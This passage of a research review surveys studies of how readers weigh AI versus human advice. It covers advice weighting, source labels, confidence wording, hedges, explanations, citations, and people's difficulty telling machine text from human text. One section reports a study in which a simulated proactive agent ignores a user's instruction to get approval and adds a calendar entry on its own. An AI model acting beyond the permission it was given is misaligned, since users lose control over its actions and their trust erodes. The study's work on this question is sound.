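Company AI comes first in one column and last in the other. The average weight of advice counts every round equally, except for a few that the researchers dropped because the advice was very close to the first forecast. The fitted weight is the single number that best predicts all the revisions together, and rounds with large gaps between forecast and advice affect it most. Suppose someone starts 100 away from the advice and moves 70 towards it, then in another round starts 10 away and moves 1. The two shares are 0.7 and 0.1, which average 0.4. The fitted weight counts each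 round by the square of its gap, so the first round counts a hundred times as much as the second and the fitted weight is about 0.69.

Since the fitted weights are so much higher than the averages, participants must have moved proportionally further when the advice was far from their first forecast. Yaniv found the reverse with historical dates. Perhaps people who had guessed wildly about grant applications knew their guesses were unreliable, and so moved further toward the advice.

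Neither column reliably ranks the sources, because the intervals overlap almost entirely and the differences between the averages are small enough to be chance. Everyone also saw the sources in the same order, with only two rounds for each and a different task every time, so the 0.65 might be due more to those two tasks than to the words "enterprise AI". The experiment does suggest that the averages for all three sources are around 0.4, close to the 0.39 that Bailey and colleagues calculated from older studies.

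### When two AI sources disagree

In two further rounds, participants saw advice from the company AI and the personal AI side by side. The fitted weights were 0.37 for the company AI, 0.28 for the personal AI and 0.35 for the participant's own first forecast, so participants did not clearly adopt either AI's advice.

In some later rounds, Liu and Sinchaisri set the company AI's figure as far from the truth as the personal AI's, but on the opposite side. Anyone who ignored their own forecast and averaged the two recommendations would have been exactly right. Participants, who didn't know about this arrangement, missed by an average of 24.9, compared with 30.3 when the researchers left the company's advice alone. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 15.4 better to 4.5 worse, so the arrangement may not have helped.

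A made-up case shows why people missed. Say the truth is 500, the personal AI recommends 560, the company AI recommends 440, and the participant's first forecast was 620. With the weights above, the final forecast is

0.35 × 620 + 0.37 × 440 + 0.28 × 560 = 536.6

The errors of the two AI sources nearly cancel, and almost all of the remaining error comes from the first forecast. When Liu and Sinchaisri applied the same weights to the real rounds, the first forecast contributed about 21 units of error on average, and the uneven weighting of the two sources contributed about 5. The average of two conflicting recommendations can be very accurate, but people who give their own opinion a third of the weight will still miss that answer. Averaging helps much less if both sources share an error.

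People may also go without a second opinion when getting one takes effort. In another part of the game, participants could see the personal AI's advice only by typing a code before time ran out. They got the advice in 51% of rounds with a four-character code and a ten-second limit, but in only 20% with a ten-character code and an eight-second limit. Twenty of the 69 participants never got it in any of these rounds. The codes grew longer as the game went on, so boredom may account for some of the decline. At work, getting a second opinion on an agent's answer usually takes more effort than typing a four-character code.

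### Source labels and bad reasoning

Many answers in a channel are arguments, such as a case for postponing a release, and readers have to notice when the argument is bad. In *Label Over Logic*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) tested whether this depends on who readers think wrote the argument. They showed 32 comments on news stories to each of 505 people in the United States. Half the comments contained a logical fallacy, such as a sweeping conclusion from one or two cases. Each participant saw the same source label on every comment, or no label at all, and rated how logical each comment was on a five-point scale. The comments were the same under every label.

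| Label on the comments | Rating of flawed comments | Trust in the commenter |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 | 3.69 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 3.39 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 3.06 |
| AI | 2.53 | 2.93 |
| No label | 2.40 | 2.83 |

Participants rated the sound comments about equally whatever the label, at 3.84 on average, so the AI label didn't make them mark everything down. They rated good reasoning about 1.3 points higher than bad when they thought an AI had written it, but only about half a point higher when they thought a person had. Those who saw either of the two mainly human labels finished about three minutes sooner and were no less confident in their ratings. Nahar and colleagues think these readers used the label as a shortcut.

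The label made a difference only when the reasoning was poor, which is when readers need to pay attention. A study that used mostly sound material would have found no preference. This helps explain why the meta-analysis found no overall preference among people who only judge advice.

The group with no label judged the flawed comments most harshly and trusted the commenter least, which is puzzling because most people would presumably assume that a person had written an ordinary news comment. Apparently readers were lenient only when told explicitly that the author was human. A colleague's post in a channel has a name and a photograph but no such statement, so it's hard to say whether readers would treat it as leniently as the comments labeled human (first row) or as critically as the unlabeled ones (last row).

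The setting also made errors unusually easy to catch. Participants had just read an introduction to logical fallacies, half of what they saw was faulty, and they were rating the comments rather than making a decision. An employee skimming a thread for an answer has had no such warning. The finding that readers judge human authors more leniently may well carry over to the workplace, but the low marks for flawed AI comments don't show that employees will catch an agent's bad arguments.

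### Losing trust and winning it back

Dietvorst and colleagues showed that people lose confidence in a machine after seeing it err, but didn't study what happens if it then behaves well. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) examined this with an agent that starts tasks without being asked. Thirty students and professionals, nearly all of whom had used AI agents, read logs of a simulated week and imagined being the user. They rated their trust in the agent from 1 to 5 after days 2, 4 and 7.

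In one log, a user taking a language class tells the agent always to get confirmation before adding anything to the calendar. On day 2, the agent proposes a review session and waits for approval. On day 4, it adds one without asking, then reports what it did. The session is correct and doesn't conflict with anything.

When the agent respected the user's wishes, ignored them once and then respected them again, average trust started at 4.43 and ended at 3.43. Readers rated the appropriateness of its last action at 4.71, so they recognised that it was behaving properly again but still trusted it less than before. Across all the logs, trust fell by an average of 1.86 points after a misstep and rose by 1.27 when good behaviour resumed. One participant wrote that after a wrong action an agent must "consistently behave well for a long time".

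The agent's work was correct throughout, so these results show how readers reacted when it misjudged how much freedom it had, not how they react to wrong answers. They minded an agent that acted without permission more than one that asked needlessly. When the user had asked for approval, readers preferred an agent that asked first but left something out to one that did the whole job without asking in 68% of comparisons. When the user had told the agent to go ahead, they preferred an agent that did so but left something out to one that asked needlessly and did the whole job in only 15%.

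An agent in a shared channel could therefore lose trust over a badly judged unprompted post even if every word is right. The lower trust would be a poor guide to its accuracy and could lead people to ignore good answers later. The evidence for this is thin, though. Oh and colleagues asked readers how much they trusted the agent but didn't test whether they would have followed its advice. In the logs, the agent also had only one chance to redeem itself, so trust might have recovered fully over a month. The study had no human assistant for comparison, and a colleague who ignored a clear instruction might lose just as much trust.

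### From strangers to colleagues

None of these experiments used a colleague. The human advisors were earlier participants, an unnamed "expert" or a news commenter, and the person taking the advice had never met them. This isolates the effect of labelling advice "human", but people in a workplace channel can also weigh what they know about their colleagues, such as who built the billing system, who tends to guess, and who will be annoyed if their advice is ignored.

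The closest evidence comes from older studies that Logg and colleagues review, in which people choosing books, films and jokes relied on their friends more than on automatic recommendations. This may be because their friends knew their taste, much as a colleague knows the project. If so, a colleague with relevant experience should get more weight than the strangers in these experiments did, though one known to bluff might get less. Algorithms' advantage over strangers could then disappear or reverse when the comparison is with an experienced colleague.

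When an agent answers questions for a whole team in a channel, people attribute every error to that one agent, and everyone who reads the thread sees the corrections. Human errors are spread over many people, and a colleague can explain what went wrong. If people lose confidence in machines after seeing them make mistakes, as Dietvorst and colleagues found, a team that corrects its agent in public may end up trusting it too little. But in a channel where nobody reports whether an answer worked, readers are like the participants who had never seen the algorithm fail, and those participants gave it more weight than they gave to people. One team could therefore over-trust an agent that another team ignores, even if it is equally accurate for both.

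The experiments that measured weights also differ from workplace channels in the form of the advice. Participants saw a bare number with a short description of its source. An agent's reply is usually confident, well-organised prose, sometimes with a list of the files it has read, and any of that could sway a reader regardless of who sent it.

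## Which signs of confidence lead readers to follow a wrong answer?

Readers who can't judge an answer directly may go by how sure the author sounds, which is often the easiest sign to notice. Psychologists call this the confidence heuristic. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, tested it with two fictional financial advisors who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One advisor's percentages roughly matched the results, while the other's were too extreme. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident advisor. According to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), people also believed the more confident advisor had been right more often, even when this was false.

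Relying on an advisor's confidence is reasonable if the advisor sounds surer when they are more likely to be right, and if other people eventually find out when the advisor was bluffing. The second condition matters a lot. *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) found that accurate advisors gained from sounding confident, while confident but inaccurate ones ended up with little credibility. But when feedback on accuracy was unavailable or costly, people went back to trusting the confident advisor. Colleagues in a channel get little feedback, so they are closer to this situation.

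*When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that reflective thinkers rated moderately confident advisors as more expert than highly confident ones. Advisors who made several predictions could also seem more expert when they sounded less sure on average, as long as their confidence varied more from one prediction to the next. This variation suggests that an advisor can tell easy questions from hard ones, and an agent that answers everything in the same assured tone gives readers no sign that it can.

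### What false confidence costs

Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. Suppose an agent answers 100 questions in a channel and sounds about 90% sure each time, but gets only 65 right. Readers who trust its tone expect about 10 wrong answers and get 35. Researchers usually measure calibration by grouping answers with similar confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. This agent's answers all fall into one group, with a gap of about 25 percentage points.

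Suppose that following a right answer saves ten minutes compared with looking it up, and that undoing the effects of a wrong one takes an hour. If the agent really were right 90 times out of 100, following every answer would save 900 minutes and lose 600, a net gain of five hours, so the readers' decision to follow it would have been sensible if its confidence had been justified. With 65 right answers, following them all saves 650 minutes and loses 2,100, a net loss of about 24 hours. Under these assumptions, following an answer saves time on average only if its chance of being right is above 60/70, or about 86%.

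The agent would help readers more by sounding sure mainly when it is right than by sounding 65% sure every time. Constant 65% confidence would fix its calibration, but readers would then know to look everything up, which avoids the loss and makes the agent useless. Suppose instead that it sounds sure on 52 of its 65 right answers and 7 of its 35 wrong ones. A confident answer then has an 88% chance of being right (52/59). Following only the confident answers saves 520 minutes and loses 420, a net saving of 100 minutes for the team, even though the agent is no more accurate.

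The same reasoning works for any confidence cue:

odds that the answer is right, given the cue = odds before the cue × (share of right answers with the cue / share of wrong answers with the cue)

In the example, the odds that the agent is right start at 65 to 35. The agent sounds sure in 80% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones, so when it sounds sure, the odds are multiplied by four, to about 7.4 to 1. A cue that is equally common in right and wrong answers leaves the odds unchanged, so readers should ignore it, however reassuring it is.

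### What readers can tell from the text

A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and these probabilities give some information about whether an answer is right. Readers don't normally see them. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how much of this information readers can get from the text. They showed 122 people a model's answers to multiple-choice or trivia questions, along with its explanations, and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced.

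One way to score these judgements is to pick a right answer and a wrong answer at random and check whether the right one got the higher confidence. Guessing would rank the right answer higher half the time. The models' own probabilities were higher for the right answer in 75–78% of such pairs, but readers' estimates were higher in only 59–60%, so readers did not get most of the information about errors that the models' probabilities contained.

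Readers also thought the models were more accurate than they were on the multiple-choice questions. That result is less informative because Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, and GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 got only about half of them right. Readers who expected the models to perform as they typically do would have overestimated their accuracy on such a hard set. The choice of questions doesn't so easily explain why readers had trouble telling right answers from wrong ones.

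In a second experiment, with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording and length of the explanations. The explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Long versions typically had 64 to 115 words and short ones 24 to 34. The shortest had about nine words and gave only the answer and the statement of confidence.

Readers trusted answers much more when the wording was more confident. They also trusted longer explanations more, but the extra length didn't help them spot errors. In pairs of one right and one wrong answer, they were more confident in the right one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with the shortest, a difference that could easily be chance. An agent that writes three paragraphs instead of three sentences may therefore gain credibility without giving readers a better reason to believe it.

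Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases where the wording matched the probability the model assigned to its answer, such as "I am not sure" with a low probability. Readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones in these cases. The researchers selected the cases from existing data and didn't test an agent that adjusts its wording as it answers. The matched wording also didn't make people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate, because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't supply a better one, though an employee who doubts an agent can ask a colleague. When participants overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions.

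### Plain statements sound certain

Most answers express neither certainty nor doubt. To find out how people read such answers, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, asked 25 people to imagine getting help from an AI agent called Marvin with questions about obscure capital cities. Participants saw only the start of each reply, such as "I'm certain it's", "I think it's" or "The answer is", so they had only the wording to go on when they chose whether to rely on Marvin or look the answer up later.

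Readers relied on Marvin about 90% of the time when the reply expressed certainty, about 10% of the time when it expressed doubt, and close to 90% of the time when it was a plain statement. Readers can therefore treat an agent as sure even when it doesn't claim to be.

Models also normally gave their answers as plain statements. Zhou and colleagues tested nine models from 2023, and without special instructions, only 5% of answers expressed any confidence or doubt. When asked to include such expressions, the models expressed confidence more often than doubt, and 47% of the confident answers were wrong. These rates may not hold for the models behind agents in 2026. The finding about readers is more likely to last, because participants were reacting to a few words that any model could write.

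The models' habits may come partly from human raters. Developers often train a model using scores from a second model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answers they will prefer. Zhou and colleagues tested one of these second models and found average scores of 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for confident ones and −1.86 for doubtful ones. The raters showed a much smaller bias against doubt. In the model's training datasets, doubtful phrases appeared in 5.02% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose.

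Zhou and colleagues also ran a game in which new participants answered 50 questions and got feedback after each one. They won a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and got nothing for looking the answer up themselves. When Marvin sounded sure only when right and doubtful only when wrong, people made the correct choice 97% of the time.

For another group, Marvin was confidently wrong five times in the first 20 questions, and participants relied on an average of 73% of those answers. Their choices were correct 76% of the time in the early rounds and only 86% of the time afterwards, even though Marvin's wording had become completely reliable. A few confident mistakes seem to have made Marvin's later signals harder to use. The exact figures are uncertain because each group had only 25 people and the researchers left out the worst-performing fifth to remove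 careless participants.

### "I'm not sure" and "it's not clear"

An agent can express doubt about itself ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or about the question ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) compared the two in *I'm Not Sure, But*, a study of 404 people who answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Three groups saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, and a fourth saw none. All four could also search the internet. Microsoft's Copilot in Bing had generated the answers in July 2023, and half of them were wrong. Half the answers began with the first-person hedge in one group and with the impersonal hedge in another.

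| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI answers, half with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI answers, half with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Only the first-person group differed clearly from the group without hedges, and Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person wording has a stronger effect. But the two hedged groups didn't differ clearly from each other in agreement or accuracy, and comparing hedged and unhedged answers within each group suggests that the other hedged wording had the stronger effect.

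| Group and AI answer | Correct without a hedge | Correct with a hedge |
|---|---|---|
| First-person group, AI right | 92.2% | 89.2% |
| First-person group, AI wrong | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group, AI right | 94.8% | 83.1% |
| Impersonal group, AI wrong | 32.8% | 48.0% |

The impersonal hedge changed more answers than the first-person hedge did when it appeared. The first-person hedge may have made people warier of the whole system, including its unhedged answers. When an unhedged answer was wrong, people in the first-person group got the question right 43.6% of the time, compared with about 33% in the other two AI groups.

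Participants' comments fit this explanation. About 21% of the first-person group attributed the hedges to the AI's own limitations, compared with 7% of the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question. The first-person group was also less willing to use the system again. An agent that keeps writing "I'm not sure" in a channel might lead colleagues to doubt its other posts too, which would be useful if they trusted it too much but harmful if they already ignored it.

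Neither kind of hedge removed overreliance. On the questions that the AI got wrong, people who never saw its answers were right 64.7% of the time, compared with 52.0% and 48.0% for the two groups who saw a wrong answer with a hedge.

### Does hedging make people reject good answers?

Hedging can make readers less likely to follow a wrong answer, but it can also make them less accurate when the AI is right. In a medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, a first-person hedge lowered accuracy by 3 points when the AI was right and raised it by about 8 when the AI was wrong. An impersonal hedge lowered accuracy by about 12 points when the AI was right and raised it by about 15 when it was wrong. Both hedges raised accuracy overall partly because half the AI's answers were wrong. The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other.

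If p is the share of hedged answers that are right, hedging changes the reader's accuracy on those answers by

gain × (1 − p) − loss × p

which is positive when p is below gain / (gain + loss). With the figures above, first-person hedges help if fewer than about 74% of the hedged answers are right, and impersonal hedges if fewer than about 57% are. An agent that is right 90% of the time and hedges everything would therefore make readers less accurate. The same agent could help them by hedging only when it has about an even chance of being right. These thresholds are rough, because they come from an exploratory analysis with wide margins of error.

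The calculation also treats the two kinds of mistake as equally bad. At Meta, following a wrong answer exposed company and user data, while doubting a right one would have taken someone a bit of time. If following a wrong answer is ten times as bad as rejecting a right one, the threshold for first-person hedges rises to about 97%. In the medical experiment, most people who saw a right answer with a hedge still answered correctly, since they could check it elsewhere. People also spent longer on answers with an impersonal hedge, at 2.23 minutes compared with 1.84 minutes for those without one.

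Marvin's game gives some evidence about the effects of too much hedging. In one version, five of the first 20 answers were right but sounded doubtful. People made the correct choice only 66% of the time in these early rounds, compared with 76% in the group that saw confident mistakes. Once the wording became reliable, they chose correctly 98% of the time, compared with 86% for the other group. Zhou and colleagues conclude that people correct their view of an underconfident system more easily than their view of an overconfident one. However, participants got feedback after every question, and a team without it might keep ignoring good answers.

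The objection is therefore strongest against hedges that appear no matter how likely the agent is to be right, and against general warnings that AI can make mistakes. If the agent hedges mostly on answers that turn out to be wrong, readers dismiss fewer correct ones.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Agents usually give reasons for an answer and may also link to the documents they used. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested explanations and sources separately. Each of 308 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions, seeing for each one a reply from "Theta", a fictional AI system that was right half the time. The replies came from ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine, in mid-2024. Some contained only an answer, while others added an explanation of up to 180 words, three links, or both.

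| What the reply contained | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In the first row, people agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong without help. The table is therefore better for comparing formats than for comparing right and wrong answers.

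Explanations increased agreement in both columns, probably because ChatGPT could make a plausible case for right and wrong answers alike. The researchers told it which answer to defend and asked why that answer was correct, whether or not it was. Readers couldn't tell the difference, rating the justifications on a seven-point scale at 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. By the odds formula, an explanation that looks equally good in both cases is no evidence that the answer is right.

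Explanations also made people less curious. Among those who saw a wrong answer, 65% wanted to ask a follow-up question when they were given only the answer, compared with 28% when it came with an explanation. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review by Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), suggests that explanations may make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate, while sources make it easier to check.

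Many people also assume that a model's explanation describes how it reached its answer. In an earlier study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT, and several read its replies this way. But a model can write a convincing justification that has little to do with how it arrived at the answer. Participants in that study accepted nine of 13 wrong first answers, with an average confidence of 6.15 out of 7.

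Sources work differently because they let readers compare the answer with something the model didn't write, such as a page of population statistics. When Theta was wrong but gave sources, people who clicked on a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't click. Some of this gap may be because more careful people click more. Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on anything.

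Although all the links in this experiment were real and relevant, sources raised people's average confidence when Theta was wrong, from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7. Fewer people agreed with its answer, however. Some participants said the mere presence of links made an answer more credible. A link to an outdated company wiki page might make a wrong answer look better supported without helping anyone correct it.

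Adding an explanation to the sources removed most of the protection that sources gave. People agreed with 76.9% of wrong answers that had both, barely less than the 78.2% for a bare answer. Explanations can still help overall. Based on the percentages in the table, someone using an agent that is right 90% of the time would make about 74% of decisions correctly with both, and 69% with sources alone. Sources alone do better only if the agent is right less than about 57% of the time. Where a wrong answer could do serious damage, a team might still prefer to see the sources first and ask for the explanation afterwards.

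A contradiction within an explanation was a more useful warning. One reply said that more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at about half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and none of the 12 for right answers did. People agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent.

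In this experiment, contradictions appeared only with wrong answers, so anyone who noticed one had good reason to reject the answer. Yet about 70% of people still agreed with those answers. The contradictions occurred naturally in only three questions, so the questions themselves may explain some of the difference. The replies were also short and on everyday subjects, and a contradiction in a long technical answer would be harder to notice. If newer models contradict themselves less, readers will have fewer chances to catch the errors that remain.

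### What people do in real conversations

An answer can sound well sourced without linking to anything, for example by beginning "According to the official policy". Biswas and Lin (2026) measured how common this is in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, using conversations that people had with AI chatbots between 2023 and 2025. They analysed 368,644 replies that made a checkable claim or recommendation and got a relevant response from the user. About 32% of these replies referred to research, reports, experts or some other authority, while only 1.3% contained a web address.

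The real gap is probably smaller. The software that detected references to authority was right only about two-thirds of the time in a small check, which would reduce the ratio from 24:1 to about 16:1. Some saved conversations had also lost their links. Even so, users could infer very little from a mention of an authority about whether they could inspect the evidence.

Biswas and Lin also looked at what people wrote next. In 28.7% of cases, people asked for support or disputed the answer. Relative to accepting the answer, asking for support was 10% more common after a hedge and disputing was 4% more common. In conversations that began with a request for technical help, asking for support was 8% more common after a hedge but disputing was 14% less common, again relative to accepting. This fits the experimental finding that doubt makes people more careful, but the difference is much smaller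 than in Marvin's game. The study can't show that the hedges caused it, since models may hedge more on questions that people would check anyway. The study would also have counted users as accepting an answer if they checked it elsewhere without mentioning it in the chat.

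## What do readers do when they cannot tell whether a person or a machine wrote the answer?

In most experiments on source labels, researchers told readers whether the advice came from a person or a machine. When a colleague copies machine text into a channel as their own, readers aren't told this and have to work out the author from the text, if they think about the question at all.

### How well can readers tell?

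*Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022) asked 4,600 people whether real users or language models of the time had written short self-descriptions for job profiles, dating sites and home rentals. In the three main experiments, participants were right 50–52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Paying them for right answers or giving them immediate feedback barely helped.

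Participants agreed with each other more often than chance would explain. They shared a set of rules, most of which were wrong.

| Feature of the text | Readers took it as a sign of | It was actually a sign of |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | A machine | A machine |
| Repetition | A machine | A machine |
| Grammatical mistakes | A machine | A person |
| Long words and unusual word pairs | A machine | A person |
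| First-person wording, mentions of family | A person | Neither |

A simple rule based only on whether other readers had found a text nonsensical or repetitive was right 58.8% of the time, so the false rules made participants less accurate. The false rules also make readers easy to fool. When Jakesch and colleagues selected the machine-written descriptions that best fitted those rules, readers judged 65.7% of them to be human, compared with 51.7% of the descriptions that people had written. Nonsense and repetition, the two valid signs, have probably become less useful since then because newer models write less nonsense.

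More recent studies have mostly had similar results. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies published in 2025 and 2026. Of 24 results on text, only two were clearly better than chance. However, Ramos based the margins of error on the number of readers, regardless of how many texts each one judged, so studies with few readers could hardly meet that standard. For example, two people who assessed applications to a physical therapy course spotted AI-written statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, but their result didn't count as clearly better than chance. The review is good evidence that most readers do badly, but not that all of them do.

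In one small study in the review, participants who were warned that their conversation partner might be an AI identified it correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% without the warning. Nearly all detection experiments ask people to look for machine text, so they may overstate how often a busy employee would notice it.

Some people are very good at telling whether a person or a machine wrote a text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, hired nine freelancers to read articles of under 1,000 words. The four who rarely or never used language models for writing flagged 56.7% of the AI articles as AI-written, but also 51.7% of the human ones. The five who often used them for writing flagged 92.7% of the AI articles and 4.0% of the human ones. The majority vote of those five was wrong on only one of the study's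 300 articles.

If one answer in five in a channel were pasted machine text, then at the rates above, a frequent user who suspected a post of being machine-written would be right about 85% of the time. A non-user would be right about 22% of the time, hardly better than the 20% expected from picking posts at random. Yet non-users were nearly as confident, averaging 4.03 out of 5 compared with 4.39 for frequent users.

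These figures may not apply to a workplace channel, where a three-sentence reply gives even a skilled reader much less evidence than an article does. Skill at recognizing one model's writing may also not transfer to the next model. One of the five frequent users caught at least 87% of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 17% of those by a newer model, o1-pro, and none after the researchers prompted o1-pro to sound more human.

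Software is better than most people at telling whether a person or a machine wrote a text. According to *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026), current language models recognise AI text about as well as specialised detectors, and can often name the company whose model wrote it. Pangram 4.1, a specialised detector, scored 97% while wrongly flagging only one human text in 10,000. Readers could therefore paste a colleague's post into a chatbot and ask, but they would first have to suspect that a machine wrote it.

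### When machine text borrows a person's credibility

Readers who don't suspect that a machine wrote an answer may give it as much credit as they would give a person's. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, tested this with 285 people in the United States. Participants read personal finance advice in the style of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner or an online forum. An AI generated the first version, and the researchers rewrote it in the other two styles without changing the facts, figures, main reasoning or recommendation. One group saw a label that matched the style, another saw no label, and a third saw a wrong label.

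Readers rated the overall quality of the AI-written text 0.47 standard deviations higher when it carried the "Expert" label than when it had no label. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader who saw the label would rate the text higher than a randomly chosen reader who saw no label about 63% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect.

Their rating of how well the advice fitted the situation rose by the same amount, but the word "Expert" may explain little of that rise. A truthful AI label raised the rating for fit by 0.40 compared with no label, almost as much as the false labels did. The result for overall quality is therefore more convincing. It is still tentative, because Kapadia and colleagues describe this comparison as exploratory and only about half of the 93 people in the mislabelled group can have seen that combination. The false labels didn't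 clearly change how much people trusted the advice or how willing they were to follow it.

People who saw no label rated the planner's style more favourably than the AI's on eight of ten measures, including trust and willingness to follow the advice. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *Trustworthy FinAInce*, analysed the same participants' answers further and found that the effects of style and label were mostly additive. An "Expert" label mainly made the source seem more knowledgeable, while style affected how clear and how safe the advice seemed. A colleague who rewrites an agent's answer in their own professional voice and posts it under their own name might therefore seem more knowledgeable, and make the advice seem clearer and safer, without having any more expertise than the agent.

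The first paper also suggests that readers look harder at text they believe a machine wrote. Differences between the styles were clearest under the AI label, while under the "Expert" label they mostly affected readability. This fits the earlier finding by Nahar and colleagues that readers accepted more bad reasoning when they thought a person had written it. But the financial advice was always sound and its content never varied, so the experiment can't show whether an "Expert" label leads people to follow a wrong answer.

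*Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023) looked at wrong answers to the kind of question that people often ask in a channel. ChatGPT answered 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a public forum where programmers help each other, and 52% of its answers contained errors. That rate is out of date because the model was GPT-3.5, but the second part of the study is still informative. In it, twelve programmers compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones, and could search the web and run the code.

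The programmers picked out the machine's answer about 81% of the time, helped by its formal style, length and sometimes its odd mistakes. Yet they failed to identify wrong answers 39% of the time, so they evidently couldn't tell from the machine's style which of its answers were wrong. Seven said its logical, thorough and readable explanations had persuaded them, and two said they had trusted wrong answers because they sounded human.

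The programmers also had some advantages over readers in a channel. They saw the two answers side by side, which makes a machine's style easier to spot, and they had come to evaluate the answers. Kabir and colleagues found no link between knowing the topic and catching the errors, but with 12 people they could easily have missed such a link.

### When suspicion falls on everyone

Readers who know that some posts come from machines can wrongly distrust people who wrote every word themselves. *AI-Mediated Communication* (Jakesch, French and colleagues, 2019) named this the replicant effect, after the artificial humans in the film *Blade Runner*. In three experiments, people read profiles of Airbnb hosts and rated each host's trustworthiness from 0 to 100. All the profiles came from real hosts, and none were written by AI.

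In the first experiment, one group believed the hosts had written all the profiles, and another believed an AI had. Average trust was 66.6 in both groups. In the second experiment, participants believed they were seeing a mix of both kinds. The more strongly they suspected that an AI had written a profile, the less they trusted the host.

For the third experiment, the researchers first had other people sort profiles by whether they sounded human or like AI. The averages below are calculated from the paper's regression results.

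| What participants believed or did | Trust in human-sounding profiles | Trust in AI-sounding profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Believed hosts wrote all the profiles | 69.3 | 71.1 |
| Believed the profiles were a mixture | 71.5 | 70.3 |
| Believed in a mixture and saw a label on each profile | 71.3 | 68.7 |
| Believed in a mixture and first rated how likely AI was | 69.4 | 66.2 |

In the second row, where participants knew that some profiles were machine-written, human-sounding profiles gained about two points of trust and AI-sounding ones lost less than one, although the replicant effect is usually described as a loss of trust. The largest fall, about five points, came when participants had to judge who or what wrote each profile before rating it. If a team behaves in the same way, asking "did AI write this?" about every post could reduce trust more than knowing that some posts are machine-written.

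Within that last group, people rated hosts 78.3 when they were sure a person had written the profile and 61.7 when they were sure an AI had. This gap is much larger than the differences in the table, but suspicion may not have caused all of it, because someone who disliked a host for other reasons may then have decided that the profile sounded artificial.

The setting also differed from a workplace. Participants rated a stranger's character rather than the accuracy of an answer, and they didn't have to book a rental. *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (2024) cites other studies that found lower trust in chats, online dating and email, so the effect isn't limited to home rentals.

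Experts also suspect people of using a machine when they haven't. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) asked 33 people with a background in machine learning whether research abstracts were human-written, machine-written or human-written and then edited by a machine. They were right in 35 of 98 cases, about as often as if they had guessed. All 32 of the human-written abstracts dated from before ChatGPT, but participants thought a machine had written or edited 18 of them. One participant thought a non-native English speaker had written an abstract, then decided from its structure that it might be a machine's. Readers in a workplace channel may likewise suspect colleagues who write formally or in a second language.

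Trying to identify the author also took up readers' attention. Participants who didn't know who had written an abstract often commented on signs of authorship, such as tone and odd phrasing. A second group, which knew the source, commented more on whether the abstract supported its claims with results and figures. Checking for that support is more useful to a reader deciding whether to follow an answer.

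Some people call a text AI-generated to complain about its quality. In *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Dibia (2026) analysed 863 critical Amazon reviews of 78 bestselling books. Reviewers suspected AI authorship in all eight book categories, including gardening. Some gave concrete evidence, such as an author who didn't seem to exist, but others apparently used "AI-generated" as shorthand for shallow or formulaic writing.

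The reverse also happens, at least in art. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 pictures was human-made and were asked to name a favourite. People were 22.1 percentage points more likely to judge a picture human-made if it was their favourite, after allowing for differences between people and between pictures. The gap was about the same for AI-made and human-made favourites. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in an experiment with poems.

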